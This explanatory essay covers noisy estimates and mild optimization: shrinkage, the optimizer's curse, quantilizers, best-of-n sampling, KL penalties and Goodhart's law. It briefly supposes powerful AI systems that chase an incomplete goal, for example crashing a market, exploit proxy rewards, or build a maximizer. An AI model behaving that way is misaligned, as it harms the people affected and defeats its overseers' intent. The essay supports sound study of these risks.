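Many decision makers have no such history. This has led to a long dispute in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The dispute began with *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that donors were comparing charities by very rough estimates of their impact, without adjusting for how rough those estimates were.

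Karnofsky's model for a good adjustment was the method BeerAdvocate, a beer review website, used to rank beers. It effectively gave each beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70. This is shrinkage with w = v/(v + 10), where v is the number of reviews. The 10 stands for the noise variance of a single review divided by the prior variance. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for using 10. Karnofsky believed it had once used a higher number and its rankings changed dramatically when it switched.

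BeerAdvocate knew the average score of all its beers, but the right comparison for a deworming charity is much less clear. Karnofsky suggested the average deworming charity, the average health charity and the average charity of any kind, and noted that nobody had the figures for any of them. He concluded that donors should adjust rough estimates heavily, but that they could rarely do this well with an explicit formula and often had to rely on intuition.

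A commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the prior. He took an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for $100, and assumed this was typical of the top 5% of charities doing such work. If the middle 95% of all such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, the typical charity saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, it saves a life for about $4,500.

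The noise variance can be just as uncertain. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reported that a leading source of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid programs had serious flaws.

The shape of the prior matters too, especially for extreme claims. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and someone claims that an action has a value of X, but the error in this estimate also has a standard deviation of X. The posterior mean is then X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Karnofsky welcomed this result because it prevents people from winning support for an action just by making wild claims about it. Toby Ord of Giving What We Can, another organization that recommended charities, agreed that estimates need adjusting but replied that a bell curve was the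 wrong prior for such cases. With a heavy-tailed prior, the posterior mean for an extreme claim can be much higher.

The most thorough criticism came in 2019 from Christian Smith, who had been mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepted that shrinkage might work very well for organizations with plenty of data on both their past estimates and the results. He argued that those data don't exist for most philanthropic decisions, and that people fill the gap with hunches. He wrote that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution" and called the practice a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has.

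Christian Smith also thought that Karnofsky's intuitive approach shouldn't be called Bayesian. He said that anyone who really had a prior could write it down and do the calculation, even if they couldn't justify the prior. He recommended looking for options that seem good under several models, and funding projects whose results people can measure soon.

A Bayesian can reply that leaving out the prior doesn't avoid this problem. Taking an estimate at face value means setting w to one, which amounts to assuming that the prior variance is infinite. Under that assumption, a charity a million times better than average would be nothing unusual. Karnofsky made a similar point about people who said their priors were too weak to matter. He argued that even limited experience of what actions usually achieve gives some idea of what to expect, and that this can matter a lot when the estimate is very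 rough.

An imperfect prior can also be better than none. In the earlier three-option example, the true values had a standard deviation of one, and the average disappointment without correction was 0.60. If the analyst corrects the estimates assuming a standard deviation of two, the average disappointment falls to 0.36. If the analyst assumes a half, the corrected estimate for the chosen option is 0.36 too low on average. The estimation errors in this example are equally large for every option, so a wrong prior makes the budget wrong but doesn't change the choice.

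When some estimates are rougher than others, the best choice can depend on the prior, but the decision maker may not need to know the prior exactly. In the example with options A and B, B has the higher posterior mean unless the prior standard deviation is above 3.3 (with a prior mean of 5) or the prior mean is above 6.75 (with a standard deviation of 2). A company that is confident in its rough figures of 5 and 2 can therefore choose B. If it isn't confident, a better estimate of A may be worth paying for.

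This doesn't fully answer Christian Smith. Showing that an infinite prior variance is absurd doesn't establish what the right variance is, and the guarantee of no expected disappointment depends on getting it right. Past results can help with this, and some planners of oil and transport projects have used them to correct their forecasts. There may be no relevant results for options unlike anything people have tried before. Whether to pick the option with the highest corrected estimate or to optimize mildly is then a separate question.

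## What is mild optimization, and how is its cost calculated?

Mild optimization is meant to limit the damage from bad estimates without correcting them, so it doesn't need a prior. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a mild optimizer called the *quantilizer* in her paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she was concerned about powerful AI systems whose goals leave out something that people care about. For example, a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market might cause a crash.

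A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each option before any optimization, such as the probability that a person would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the options by estimate and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose a charity has five fundraising plans. The base distribution is how often its staff would choose each plan, and a model estimates how much money each would raise.

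| Plan | Base probability | Estimate | Probability under a 10% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $100,000 | 20% |
| B | 4% | $80,000 | 40% |
| C | 8% | $70,000 | 40% |
| D | 26% | $50,000 | 0% |
| E | 60% | $40,000 | 0% |

Plans A and B make up 6% of the base distribution, so the quantilizer takes only half of plan C's 8% to reach 10%. Dividing the share taken from each plan by 10% gives the probabilities in the last column. Argmax would always pick plan A.

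The value of q sets how strongly the quantilizer optimizes. At 100%, it copies the staff's own choices. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that as q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes argmax over the options that the staff might choose.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Because the quantilizer divides base probabilities by q, it can't make any option more than 1/q times as likely as before. This limits the harm from anything the estimates leave out. Let h(a) be the harm that option a would do, which must be zero or more. Let D(a) be the option's base probability and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. If the harm averages C under the base distribution, then

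average harm under the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]h(a) = C/q.

On average, a 10% quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much harm as choosing at random from the base distribution, and a 1% quantilizer does at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the harm is or which options cause it.

For example, suppose plan A would do $20,000 of damage to the charity's reputation and the other plans would do none. The model does not account for this damage. The staff choose plan A 2% of the time, so the damage averages $400 under the base distribution. The quantilizer chooses it 20% of the time, for an average of $4,000, which is exactly the limit. Argmax always chooses it, so the damage is $20,000.

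Argmax has no such limit, because it may pick an option that people hardly ever choose. If the staff would choose plan A only once in a million times, the plan could do $400 million of damage and the base average would still be $400. Argmax would cause the full $400 million of damage, while the quantilizer's average would still be at most $4,000. If the staff would never choose plan A, their behavior would put no limit on the damage. Carey shows that the same problem affects a program that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of estimated value and similarity to human behavior. When the actions form a continuum, each one has a base probability of zero.

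The quantilizer also has the highest average estimate of any rule with this guarantee. A rule with the guarantee can't raise any option's probability above 1/q times its base probability, because if that option caused all the harm, the rule would break the limit. Within that cap, a rule gets the highest average estimate by giving the top-ranked options as much probability as it can, which is what the quantilizer does.

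The guarantee also limits disappointment if overestimates are treated as harms and underestimates count as zero. If overestimates average k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's average disappointment is at most k/q. For bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of one, k is 0.40, so the limit for a 10% quantilizer is 4.0. If all the options were equally good, the average disappointment would be 1.75. The limit is higher because it also covers the worst case, in which all the overestimates are among the top-ranked options.

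### What the base distribution has to be like

The guarantee is only useful if the base distribution does little harm. In the blog post *When to use quantilization*, Carey gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible mistakes, but shouldn't leave out ones they often make. If the charity's staff regularly damaged its reputation, a 10% quantilizer could do so up to ten times as much.

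A quantilizer can cause large expected harm even when ordinary actions have little *net* harm on average. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. These cancel out under the base distribution, but if the top 10% by estimate are all harmful, the quantilizer loses 100 on average. Carey's version of the guarantee covers this case: if hidden benefits can be as large as c, the possible loss increases by c(1 − q)/q, or 9c for a 10% quantilizer. MIRI similarly warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected value.

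MIRI also mentions repeated choices as a weakness. If a 10% quantilizer makes two separate choices, it can make a particular pair of actions up to 100 times as likely, and with ten choices the factor is up to ten billion. This matters when the harm comes from the combination, as when a series of ordinary trades together causes a crash. If the harms of the separate choices add up, the total stays within ten times the base average. Ranking whole sequences of actions and quantilizing once would also keep the factor at ten, but the program would have to plan every action in advance.

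Using a quantilizer also requires knowing the base distribution or being able to sample from it. Carey notes that a program trained on examples of human behavior only approximates the true quantilizer, so its results may be worse than the guarantee. According to LessWrong's *Quantilization*, the quantilizer is more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Best-of-n and other mild optimizers

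*Best-of-n sampling* is a similar rule that AI developers do use. A program draws n outputs from a language model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The model's normal outputs are the base distribution. AI researchers usually call the score a "proxy reward" and the true value a "true" or "gold" reward. Best-of-n is argmax over a short random list, but it is milder than searching everything the model could write.

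Best-of-n is also guaranteed to do at most n times as much harm on average as the base distribution. If the harm of one draw averages C, the total harm of n draws averages nC, and the selected output can't do more harm than all n together. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the exact change in each output's probability. When no two outputs have the same score, an output that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. For best-of-10, this factor is almost ten at the very top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. For a 10% quantilizer, it is ten throughout the top 10% and zero below that.

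*Soft best-of-n*, from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), also draws n outputs but doesn't always return the top one. In the notation of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), it picks output i with probability proportional to e^(λV(i)). If three outputs have estimates of −0.3, 0.4 and 1.1, it picks them 14%, 28% and 57% of the time when λ is 1, and picks the top one 97% of the time when λ is 5. When λ is 0, it picks at random, which gives the base distribution back. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the original paper, λ is defined the other way round, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization. The argument about total harm applies here too, so the limit is again nC.

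Another approach is to penalize a program for moving away from the base distribution. The usual measure of this is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each option, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its base probability, then average these logarithms over the options that the new rule picks. The result is zero if nothing has changed. The program then maximizes

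average estimate − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the solution, each option's probability is proportional to its base probability times e^(V/β). A large β keeps the program close to the base distribution, and a β near zero brings it close to argmax.

Calculating this solution exactly is impractical for a language model because it would require summing over every possible continuation of a text. Developers instead train the model toward it or approximate it by sampling. Khalaf and colleagues found that best-of-n comes very close to it if the program chooses n at random, by adding one to a number drawn from a Poisson distribution. When the scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence is within 0.007 of the exact solution's at the same average score.

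A KL penalty gives the highest average estimate for a given KL divergence, but it doesn't put a fixed limit on how much more likely an option can become. Suppose the estimates under the base distribution follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. A 10% quantilizer has an average estimate of 1.75 and a KL divergence of 2.30. A KL penalty can reach the same average with a KL divergence of only 1.54, but it makes an option six standard deviations above the mean about 8,000 times as likely. If the options with extreme estimates are also the harmful ones, average harm can be far more than ten times the base average.

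*Satisficing* means accepting any option whose estimate reaches a threshold. Whether it guarantees a limit on harm depends on how the program searches. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a program that draws from the base distribution until an output passes. If a fraction w of outputs would pass, this program is equivalent to a quantilizer with q = w and takes 1/w draws on average. But a threshold that seems modest may pass only one output in 1,000, in which case the harm limit is 1,000 times the base average.

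A satisficer that searches in some other way has no such limit, because the highest-scoring option also passes the threshold. It might build a maximizer, since that would be an effective way to get a high enough score. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid building one. If people would build a maximizer once in a million times, a 10% quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000.

### Comparing q and n

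A quantilizer and best-of-n can be put on the same scale by their average rank. An option's rank here is the share of the base distribution that it outscores. The quantilizer picks evenly from ranks between 1 − q and 1, so its average rank is 1 − q/2. With no ties, the average rank of the best of n draws is n/(n + 1). Setting these equal gives

n = 2/q − 1.

A 10% quantilizer therefore has the same average rank as best-of-19, which is 95%.

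The KL divergence of a quantilizer is log(1/q), because every option it can pick becomes exactly 1/q times as likely, ignoring ties and options only partly inside the top fraction. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the selected output. Since log u averages −1/n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| q | Matching n | Average rank | KL, quantilizer | KL, best-of-n | Harm limit, quantilizer | Harm limit, best-of-n |
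|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 0.69 | 0.43 | 2C | 3C |
| 10% | 19 | 95% | 2.30 | 2.00 | 10C | 19C |
| 1% | 199 | 99.5% | 4.61 | 4.30 | 100C | 199C |

At the same average rank, best-of-n has a lower KL divergence from the base distribution than a quantilizer, but its harm limit is up to about twice as high. No rule can have a much lower KL divergence than best-of-n at the same average rank. For an average rank of 95%, the minimum is 1.996, and best-of-19 has 1.997. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for average scores in experiments. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a conversion between n and β, so a KL penalty can be compared on the same scale.

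Many papers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, always picking the better one gives a KL divergence of 0.69, while the formula gives 2.00 at n = 19 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws. It can be far too high for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers account for most of the probability.

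### Modeled cost and true cost

The *modeled cost* of mild optimization is the average estimated value of the option argmax picks minus that of the option the mild optimizer picks. The *true cost* is the same difference, calculated with true values instead of estimates.

A model-based comparison normally gives the modeled cost. The charity's analyst would start with the estimate for plan A, $100,000, and subtract the average estimate for the quantilizer's choices, which is $80,000 (20% of $100,000, 40% of $80,000 and 40% of $70,000). The analyst would then report that the quantilizer costs the charity $20,000. But this calculation scores both rules with the same estimates they used to choose plans. If plan A ranked first because its estimate was too high, the analyst would be counting that error as money the quantilizer gave up.

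Suppose plan A really does have $20,000 of hidden damage and the other estimates are correct.

| | Argmax | 10% quantilizer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 (modeled cost) |
| Average true value | $80,000 | $76,000 | $4,000 (true cost) |
| Average disappointment | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |

The true cost is a fifth of the modeled cost. If the damage were $50,000 instead, the quantilizer would average $70,000 and argmax would get $50,000, so the true cost would be −$20,000. The modeled cost would still be $20,000, because it is calculated without using true values.

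Comparisons by rank have the same limitation. Beirami and colleagues calculate a *win rate*, which is how often an output from best-of-n outscores an ordinary output from the same model. For best-of-19 it is 95%, the same as the average rank. But the win rate is based on the same scores used to pick the output, so it would be 95% even if those scores were random numbers.

The modeled cost also grows with the number of options the analyst considers. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a 10% quantilizer has a modeled cost of about 0.8 standard deviations for 100 options, 1.5 for 1,000 and 3.1 for a million, even though the true cost is zero in every case.

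Since an estimate is the true value plus an error, the two costs are related by

modeled cost = true cost + (argmax's disappointment − the mild optimizer's disappointment),

with each term an average. The modeled cost is therefore too high whenever argmax disappoints more than the mild optimizer does. It would be wrong to subtract the whole of argmax's disappointment, because a mild optimizer also favors high estimates and so has some disappointment of its own.

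## How much of the modeled cost is real when errors are well behaved?

How much more argmax disappoints than a mild optimizer depends on how true values rise with estimates. The *response curve*, f(v) = E[m | V = v], is the average true value of options with estimate v. If fundraising plans with an estimate of $100,000 raise $70,000 on average, then f($100,000) is $70,000. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) call it the "posterior mean quality function". In their model, a firm should implement an idea if the curve's value at the idea's estimate exceeds the cost of implementation.

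If the options are independent draws from one population and their estimates are equally noisy, an option's own estimate is all the evidence there is about it. Then

true cost = average f(argmax's estimate) − average f(mild optimizer's estimate).

Suppose argmax picks an option with an estimate of 10 and the mild optimizer picks one with an estimate of 8. The modeled cost is 2. If the response curve rises by 1 between those two estimates, the true cost is 1, and if the curve is flat, the true cost is zero. The true cost depends only on how much the curve rises between the two estimates, so adding 50 to every estimate would make the forecasts far too high but change neither cost.

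### Bell-curve errors

Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², and errors follow an independent bell curve with mean zero and variance t². Estimates then have a variance of s² + t². Let a = s²/(s² + t²). The covariance between m − aV and V is

s² − a(s² + t²) = 0.

For two quantities with a joint bell curve, zero covariance implies independence. The average of m − aV is therefore the same at every estimate, namely (1 − a)μ, which gives

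f(v) = av + (1 − a)μ.

The response curve is a straight line with slope a, which is the shrinkage formula with a in place of w. Epidemiologists call a the *reliability ratio*. In *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, it determines how much noise in a measured exposure flattens the fitted line between exposure and illness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same line for AI outputs chosen by a scorer. They interpret it as optimization effort going to true value and noise in proportion to their variances.

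Because the slope is the same everywhere,

true cost = a × modeled cost.

This rule and the worked figures below follow from the algebra and do not come from a published study of mild optimization.

Suppose there are 1,000 options whose true values and errors both have mean zero and variance one, so a is one half, and the base distribution gives every option the same chance. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 estimates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so argmax picks an option with an average estimate of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29. The top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a 10% quantilizer picks an option with an average estimate of 2.48 and an average true value of 1.24. Quantilizing therefore has a modeled cost of 2.10 and a true cost of 1.05.

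Noisier estimates make the modeled cost larger and the true cost smaller. In the next table, the variance of the true values stays at one and only the variance of the errors changes.

| Error variance (t²) | Slope (a) | Modeled cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.5 |

An analyst with very rough estimates would therefore report the largest loss from mild optimization when the real loss is smallest. Noise spreads the estimates out, which widens the gap between the top score and the rest, but it also makes the ranking a worse guide to true value.

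### Absolute and relative cost

The discount on the modeled cost applies equally to argmax's gain over a random pick. In the example with a slope of one half, that gain appears to be 4.58 but is really 2.29. The quantilizer gives up 2.10 of the apparent gain and 1.05 of the real one, which is 46% in both cases. The slope cancels out of this percentage, so better or worse estimates don't change it. The percentage does vary with the number of options, and the 10% quantilizer gives up about 31% of the gain with 100 options and 64% with a million.

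The cost as a percentage of total value behaves differently. Suppose every option is worth 20 more, for instance because a charity has regular donors who give the same amount under any fundraising plan.

| | Argmax | 10% quantilizer | Cost | Share of gain over a random pick | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 24.58 | 22.48 | 2.10 | 46% | 8.5% |
| True values | 22.29 | 21.24 | 1.05 | 46% | 4.7% |

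The share of the total falls by almost half because the baseline of 20 is real and gets no discount. But this percentage is a poor measure of the rule itself, because it depends on the size of the baseline. With a baseline of 200, it would be 1.0% in estimates and 0.5% in true values, though the quantilizer would be choosing exactly the same options. The share of the total might be useful to someone deciding whether the charity can accept the loss from using a quantilizer, but someone who paid for the model to find better plans would care more about losing 46% of the improvement.

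Either way, argmax is still better on average here. The best of the 1,000 options has an average true value of 3.24 (without the baseline), so the average regret is 0.95 for argmax and 2.00 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer picks a better option than argmax only about one time in six. Argmax's pick tends to be worth less than its estimate, but that is no reason to pick another option, because the option with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true value as long as the slope is positive.

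Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this situation "regressional Goodhart" and consider it the simplest form of Goodhart's law and an unavoidable one. In the example, the slope stays at one half, so an estimate that is one point higher still means a true value half a point higher on average, even among the top options. The correlation between estimates and true values does fall, which can make the score look as if it has stopped working. It is 0.71 across all options, but 0.38 within the top 10% and 0.30 within the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with bell curves this correlation goes to zero as selection becomes stricter, though extremely slowly. It falls because the top estimates are close together, so noise accounts for more of the differences among them.

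### Other distributions of true value

True values often don't follow a bell curve. If the errors still do, *Tweedie's formula* gives the response curve. Geneticists use it to correct the estimated effects of gene variants that they picked out for having large estimates. In *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, the formula appears for errors with a variance of one. For a variance of t² it becomes

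f(v) = v + t² × (slope of log p at v),

where p(v) is how common estimates of v are. An analyst can therefore draw the response curve from a large set of estimates without knowing how the true values are distributed.

Differentiating f gives a second useful result:

slope of f at v = (variance of true values among options with estimate v) ÷ t².

If the errors are independent of the true values and follow the same bell curve for every option, the response curve can't slope downward, because its slope is proportional to a variance, which can't be negative. No rule based only on the estimates then beats argmax on average, however the true values are distributed. The curve can slope downward, making a lower estimate the better choice, only with some other kind of error.

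The slope can still be far from the one in the simple formula. Suppose half of the 1,000 options are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0, with the same errors as before. Argmax picks a good option 97% of the time and the 10% quantilizer does so 87% of the time, so the true cost is 0.10, while the modeled cost is about 1.6. Once an option's estimate is high enough that the option is almost certainly good, a higher estimate adds almost nothing to its expected value.

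El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a case in which the curve becomes completely flat. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each estimate adds an error from an exponential distribution, which is always positive and falls off more slowly than a bell curve. The distribution of likely true values is the same for every estimate above 1. If the errors average 0.1, the options with estimates above 1 make up almost exactly the top 10%, and their average true value is 0.90. A 10% quantilizer and argmax therefore both get 0.90. With 1,000 options, the modeled cost would be about 0.42 and the true cost practically zero.

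Heavy-tailed true values have the opposite effect, because a very high estimate may then come from a truly exceptional option. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for A/B tests at Meta that allows for this by using a wider prior for experiments with more extreme estimates. The discount therefore almost disappears at the extremes. With the error variance and the prior setting both at one, the correction subtracts 0.89 from an estimate of 2.48, 0.70 from 4.58 and only 0.04 from 100, whereas ordinary shrinkage would halve all three.

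If this correction matched the real response curve, the true gap between options with estimates of 4.58 and 2.48 would be about 2.3, slightly more than the modeled gap of 2.1. Mudd and colleagues built the vanishing discount into their method, so it isn't evidence that product changes are heavy-tailed. The comparison still shows that two reasonable assumptions about exceptional options can lead to true costs that differ by a factor of two.

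### Errors that all options share

An error that adds the same amount to every estimate leaves the gap between them intact, but some shared errors multiply the estimates. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* (Stram, Preston and colleagues, 2015) describes attempts to reconstruct the radiation doses of people who lived near the Hanford nuclear site in the 1940s. The calculations depend on how much radioactive iodine the site released. If that figure is 25% too high, the calculated doses and the differences between them are also 25% too high. Likewise, a model that overestimates every donation by 25% will turn a true cost of $16,000 into a modeled cost of $20,000. Selection doesn't cause this change in the gap, and an underestimate is just as possible.

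Shared errors can also mislead someone who measures the response curve from past decisions. Imagine an oil company that chooses among 1,000 drilling plans each year. The plans' true values have a variance of one, and the only error shifts all of a year's estimates by the same amount. This shift varies from year to year, also with a variance of one. Each year's ranking is perfect, so a 10% quantilizer's modeled and true costs are both 1.49. But if the company plots results against estimates for all years together, it will find a slope of one half and conclude that the quantilizer costs only 0.74. The true cost depends on the slope among options in the same decision, which here is one.

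### Estimates that are already predictions

In the bell-curve example, each estimate V scatters around a fixed true value m, so E[V | m] = m. Statisticians call this *classical error*, and it is typical of a measuring instrument or an average from a random sample. With *Berkson error*, which Joseph Berkson described in 1950, the true values scatter around the estimate, so E[m | V] = V. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes Berkson error as classical error "flipped", and gives the example of assigning everyone in a group the group's average.

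Stram and colleagues illustrate Berkson error with a chain of islands contaminated by a nuclear accident. Researchers know the average dose on each island very accurately, but not where each resident spent their time, so they use the island's average as every resident's estimated dose. If two islands have averages of 10 and 6, residents of the first received on average 4 more units than residents of the second, even if individual doses vary enormously.

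Under Berkson error, the response curve is f(v) = v, which has a slope of one. The modeled cost therefore equals the true cost on average, even if the estimates are very inaccurate, and neither argmax nor the quantilizer has any expected disappointment.

A posterior mean has Berkson error by construction. Stram and colleagues note that the most common correction for noisy exposures in epidemiology replaces each measurement with the average true exposure of people who have that measurement, which turns classical error into Berkson error. In the example with 1,000 options, shrinkage halves the estimates, so argmax scores 2.29 and the quantilizer scores 1.24. The modeled cost is now 1.05, the same as the true cost. Once the estimates have been corrected, discounting the modeled cost again would understate the true cost.

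We can't always tell which kind of error an estimate has. Hyslop and Imbens (2000), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, point out that survey respondents who know they are unsure of a figure may report their best prediction. Their errors are then unrelated to the figure they report but related to the true one, the reverse of classical error. An experienced manager's forecast may have the same kind of error if the manager has allowed for how such projects usually turn out. A statistical model's predictions may too, provided they are right on average for the options under consideration. A good record on past cases isn't enough, as Bastani and colleagues' example of a calibrated model showed.

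For some objectives the errors are so small that the distinction hardly matters. Suppose a delivery company compares routes on an accurate map. If the routes' true lengths have a standard deviation of 10 kilometers and the map's errors have a standard deviation of half a kilometer, the slope is 100/100.25, or 0.998. A mild optimizer that accepts a route 6 kilometers longer than the shortest on the map will add very nearly 6 kilometers of driving. Gao and colleagues show that the straight line remains a good approximation when true values follow a bell curve and the errors are small, even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. The slope could be much lower if the company uses length as a stand-in for delivery time, because the errors would then include the effects of traffic.

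### Scores that hide real differences

The slope can also be greater than one, in which case the true cost is larger than the modeled cost. This happens when estimates understate how much options differ. Let c be the covariance between true values and errors, which is negative if good options tend to get estimates that are too low. With bell curves, the slope becomes

a = (s² + c) / (s² + t² + 2c).

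The table shows the result when true values have a variance of 4 and errors have a variance of 1.

| Covariance (c) | Kind of estimate | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exaggerates good options | 0.71 |
| 0 | Classical error | 0.80 |
| −1 | Berkson error | 1.00 |
| −1.5 | Too cautious about good options | 1.25 |

The slope is positive in every row, and no possible covariance could make it negative with these variances. The covariance can't be below −s × t, so s² + c is positive if true values vary more than errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that under this condition, optimizing the score also optimizes the goal, which it calls the "benign" case. If errors vary more than true values, a strong enough negative covariance can make the slope negative.

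Excessive shrinkage is one cause of a slope above one. Suppose the analyst with 1,000 options believes true values have a standard deviation of one half, when it is really one. The analyst then multiplies every estimate by 0.2 instead of 0.5 and reports a modeled cost of 0.42. The choices are the same as before, so the true cost is still 1.05, two and a half times the modeled cost.

Another cause is a score that *saturates*, meaning that it rises more slowly, or stops rising, as options get better. Restaurants with average ratings of 4.8 and 4.9 stars may differ much more than their ratings do, because nobody can give more than five. Suppose a score equals the true value up to 1 but adds only a tenth of any value beyond that, so an option worth 3 scores 1.2. With 1,000 options whose true values have a mean of zero and a variance of one, argmax picks the best option, worth 3.24, and the 10%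 quantilizer gets 1.75. The true cost is 1.49, but the scores are 1.22 and 1.08, for a modeled cost of only 0.15.

This applies only if the score still ranks the best options correctly. If it gives the entire top 10% the same maximum score, argmax has to choose among them at random, as the quantilizer does. Both rules then get 1.75, so the quantilizer does no worse than argmax, and both have a regret of 1.49.

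## When does choosing below the top score give more true value?

Choosing a lower-scoring option can give more true value on average only if the response curve falls somewhere between that option's estimate and the highest one. If the curve is flat over that range, both choices give the same true value on average, and if it rises throughout, choosing the top-scoring option gives more.

Suppose a planner has 10,000 options. The estimates for 9,990 of them are exactly right and are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other ten each have an estimate of 1.1 but a true value of zero, perhaps because of a mistake in the planner's spreadsheet. The response curve therefore climbs steadily to 1 and then drops to zero. The table compares argmax with quantilizers that draw from different fractions of the list, when every option has the same base probability.

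| Rule | Average estimate | Average true value | Modeled cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1% | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −0.90 |
| Top 4.5% | 0.98 | 0.956 | 0.12 | −0.96 |
| Top 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.90 |
| Random pick | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.50 |

Argmax gets no true value, which is worse than picking at random. A quantilizer that draws from the top 0.1% also gets none, because the ten bad options fill that fraction. Mild optimization helps here only if the fraction is large enough to include other options too.

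The best fraction balances two losses. Let c be the share of bad options, here 0.1%, and let q be the top fraction the quantilizer picks from. It picks a bad option with probability c/q, and the good options it picks average about 1 − q/2. The total loss is therefore about c/q + q/2, which is smallest when q = √(2c), or 4.5%, where each term is about 0.022. Picking from the top 1% does as well as picking from the top 20%, because the top 1% carries a 10% chance of a bad option, while the top 20% carries almost no such chance but has worse good options on average.

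The planner would need to know c to find this fraction. With 100 bad options instead of ten, the best fraction would be 14%, and the 4.5% quantilizer would get only 0.76. With no bad options, the 4.5% quantilizer would get 0.98 and argmax would get 1.00. Compared with argmax, the quantilizer therefore loses 0.02 when the estimates are sound and gains 0.96 when ten of them are badly wrong. Someone who knew the whole response curve could do better than either rule by picking an option with an estimate just below 1.

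A longer search can also make the result worse. If a program draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest estimate, the average true value of the kept option rises from 0.90 at n = 10 to a maximum of 0.94 at n = 31, then falls to 0.90 at n = 100 and 0.37 at n = 1,000.

Ordinary checks of the estimates would probably miss the problem. Across all 10,000 options, the correlation between estimates and true values is 0.99. If the planner tested 100 options chosen at random, they would have a 90% chance of finding no errors.

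### Heavy-tailed errors

In this example, the errors occur in exactly the options that argmax picks. Errors that are independent of true value can also turn the curve down, but not if they all follow the same bell curve, as the previous section showed. This can happen, for example, if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that large errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

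*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) studies a simple model of this. Half the firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0, and a firm's performance is its skill plus luck. An observer looks only at firms whose performance is above some threshold. The table gives the share of these firms that have a skill of 1, both when luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and when it follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails.

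| Threshold | High-skill share, bell-curve luck | High-skill share, Cauchy luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 50% |

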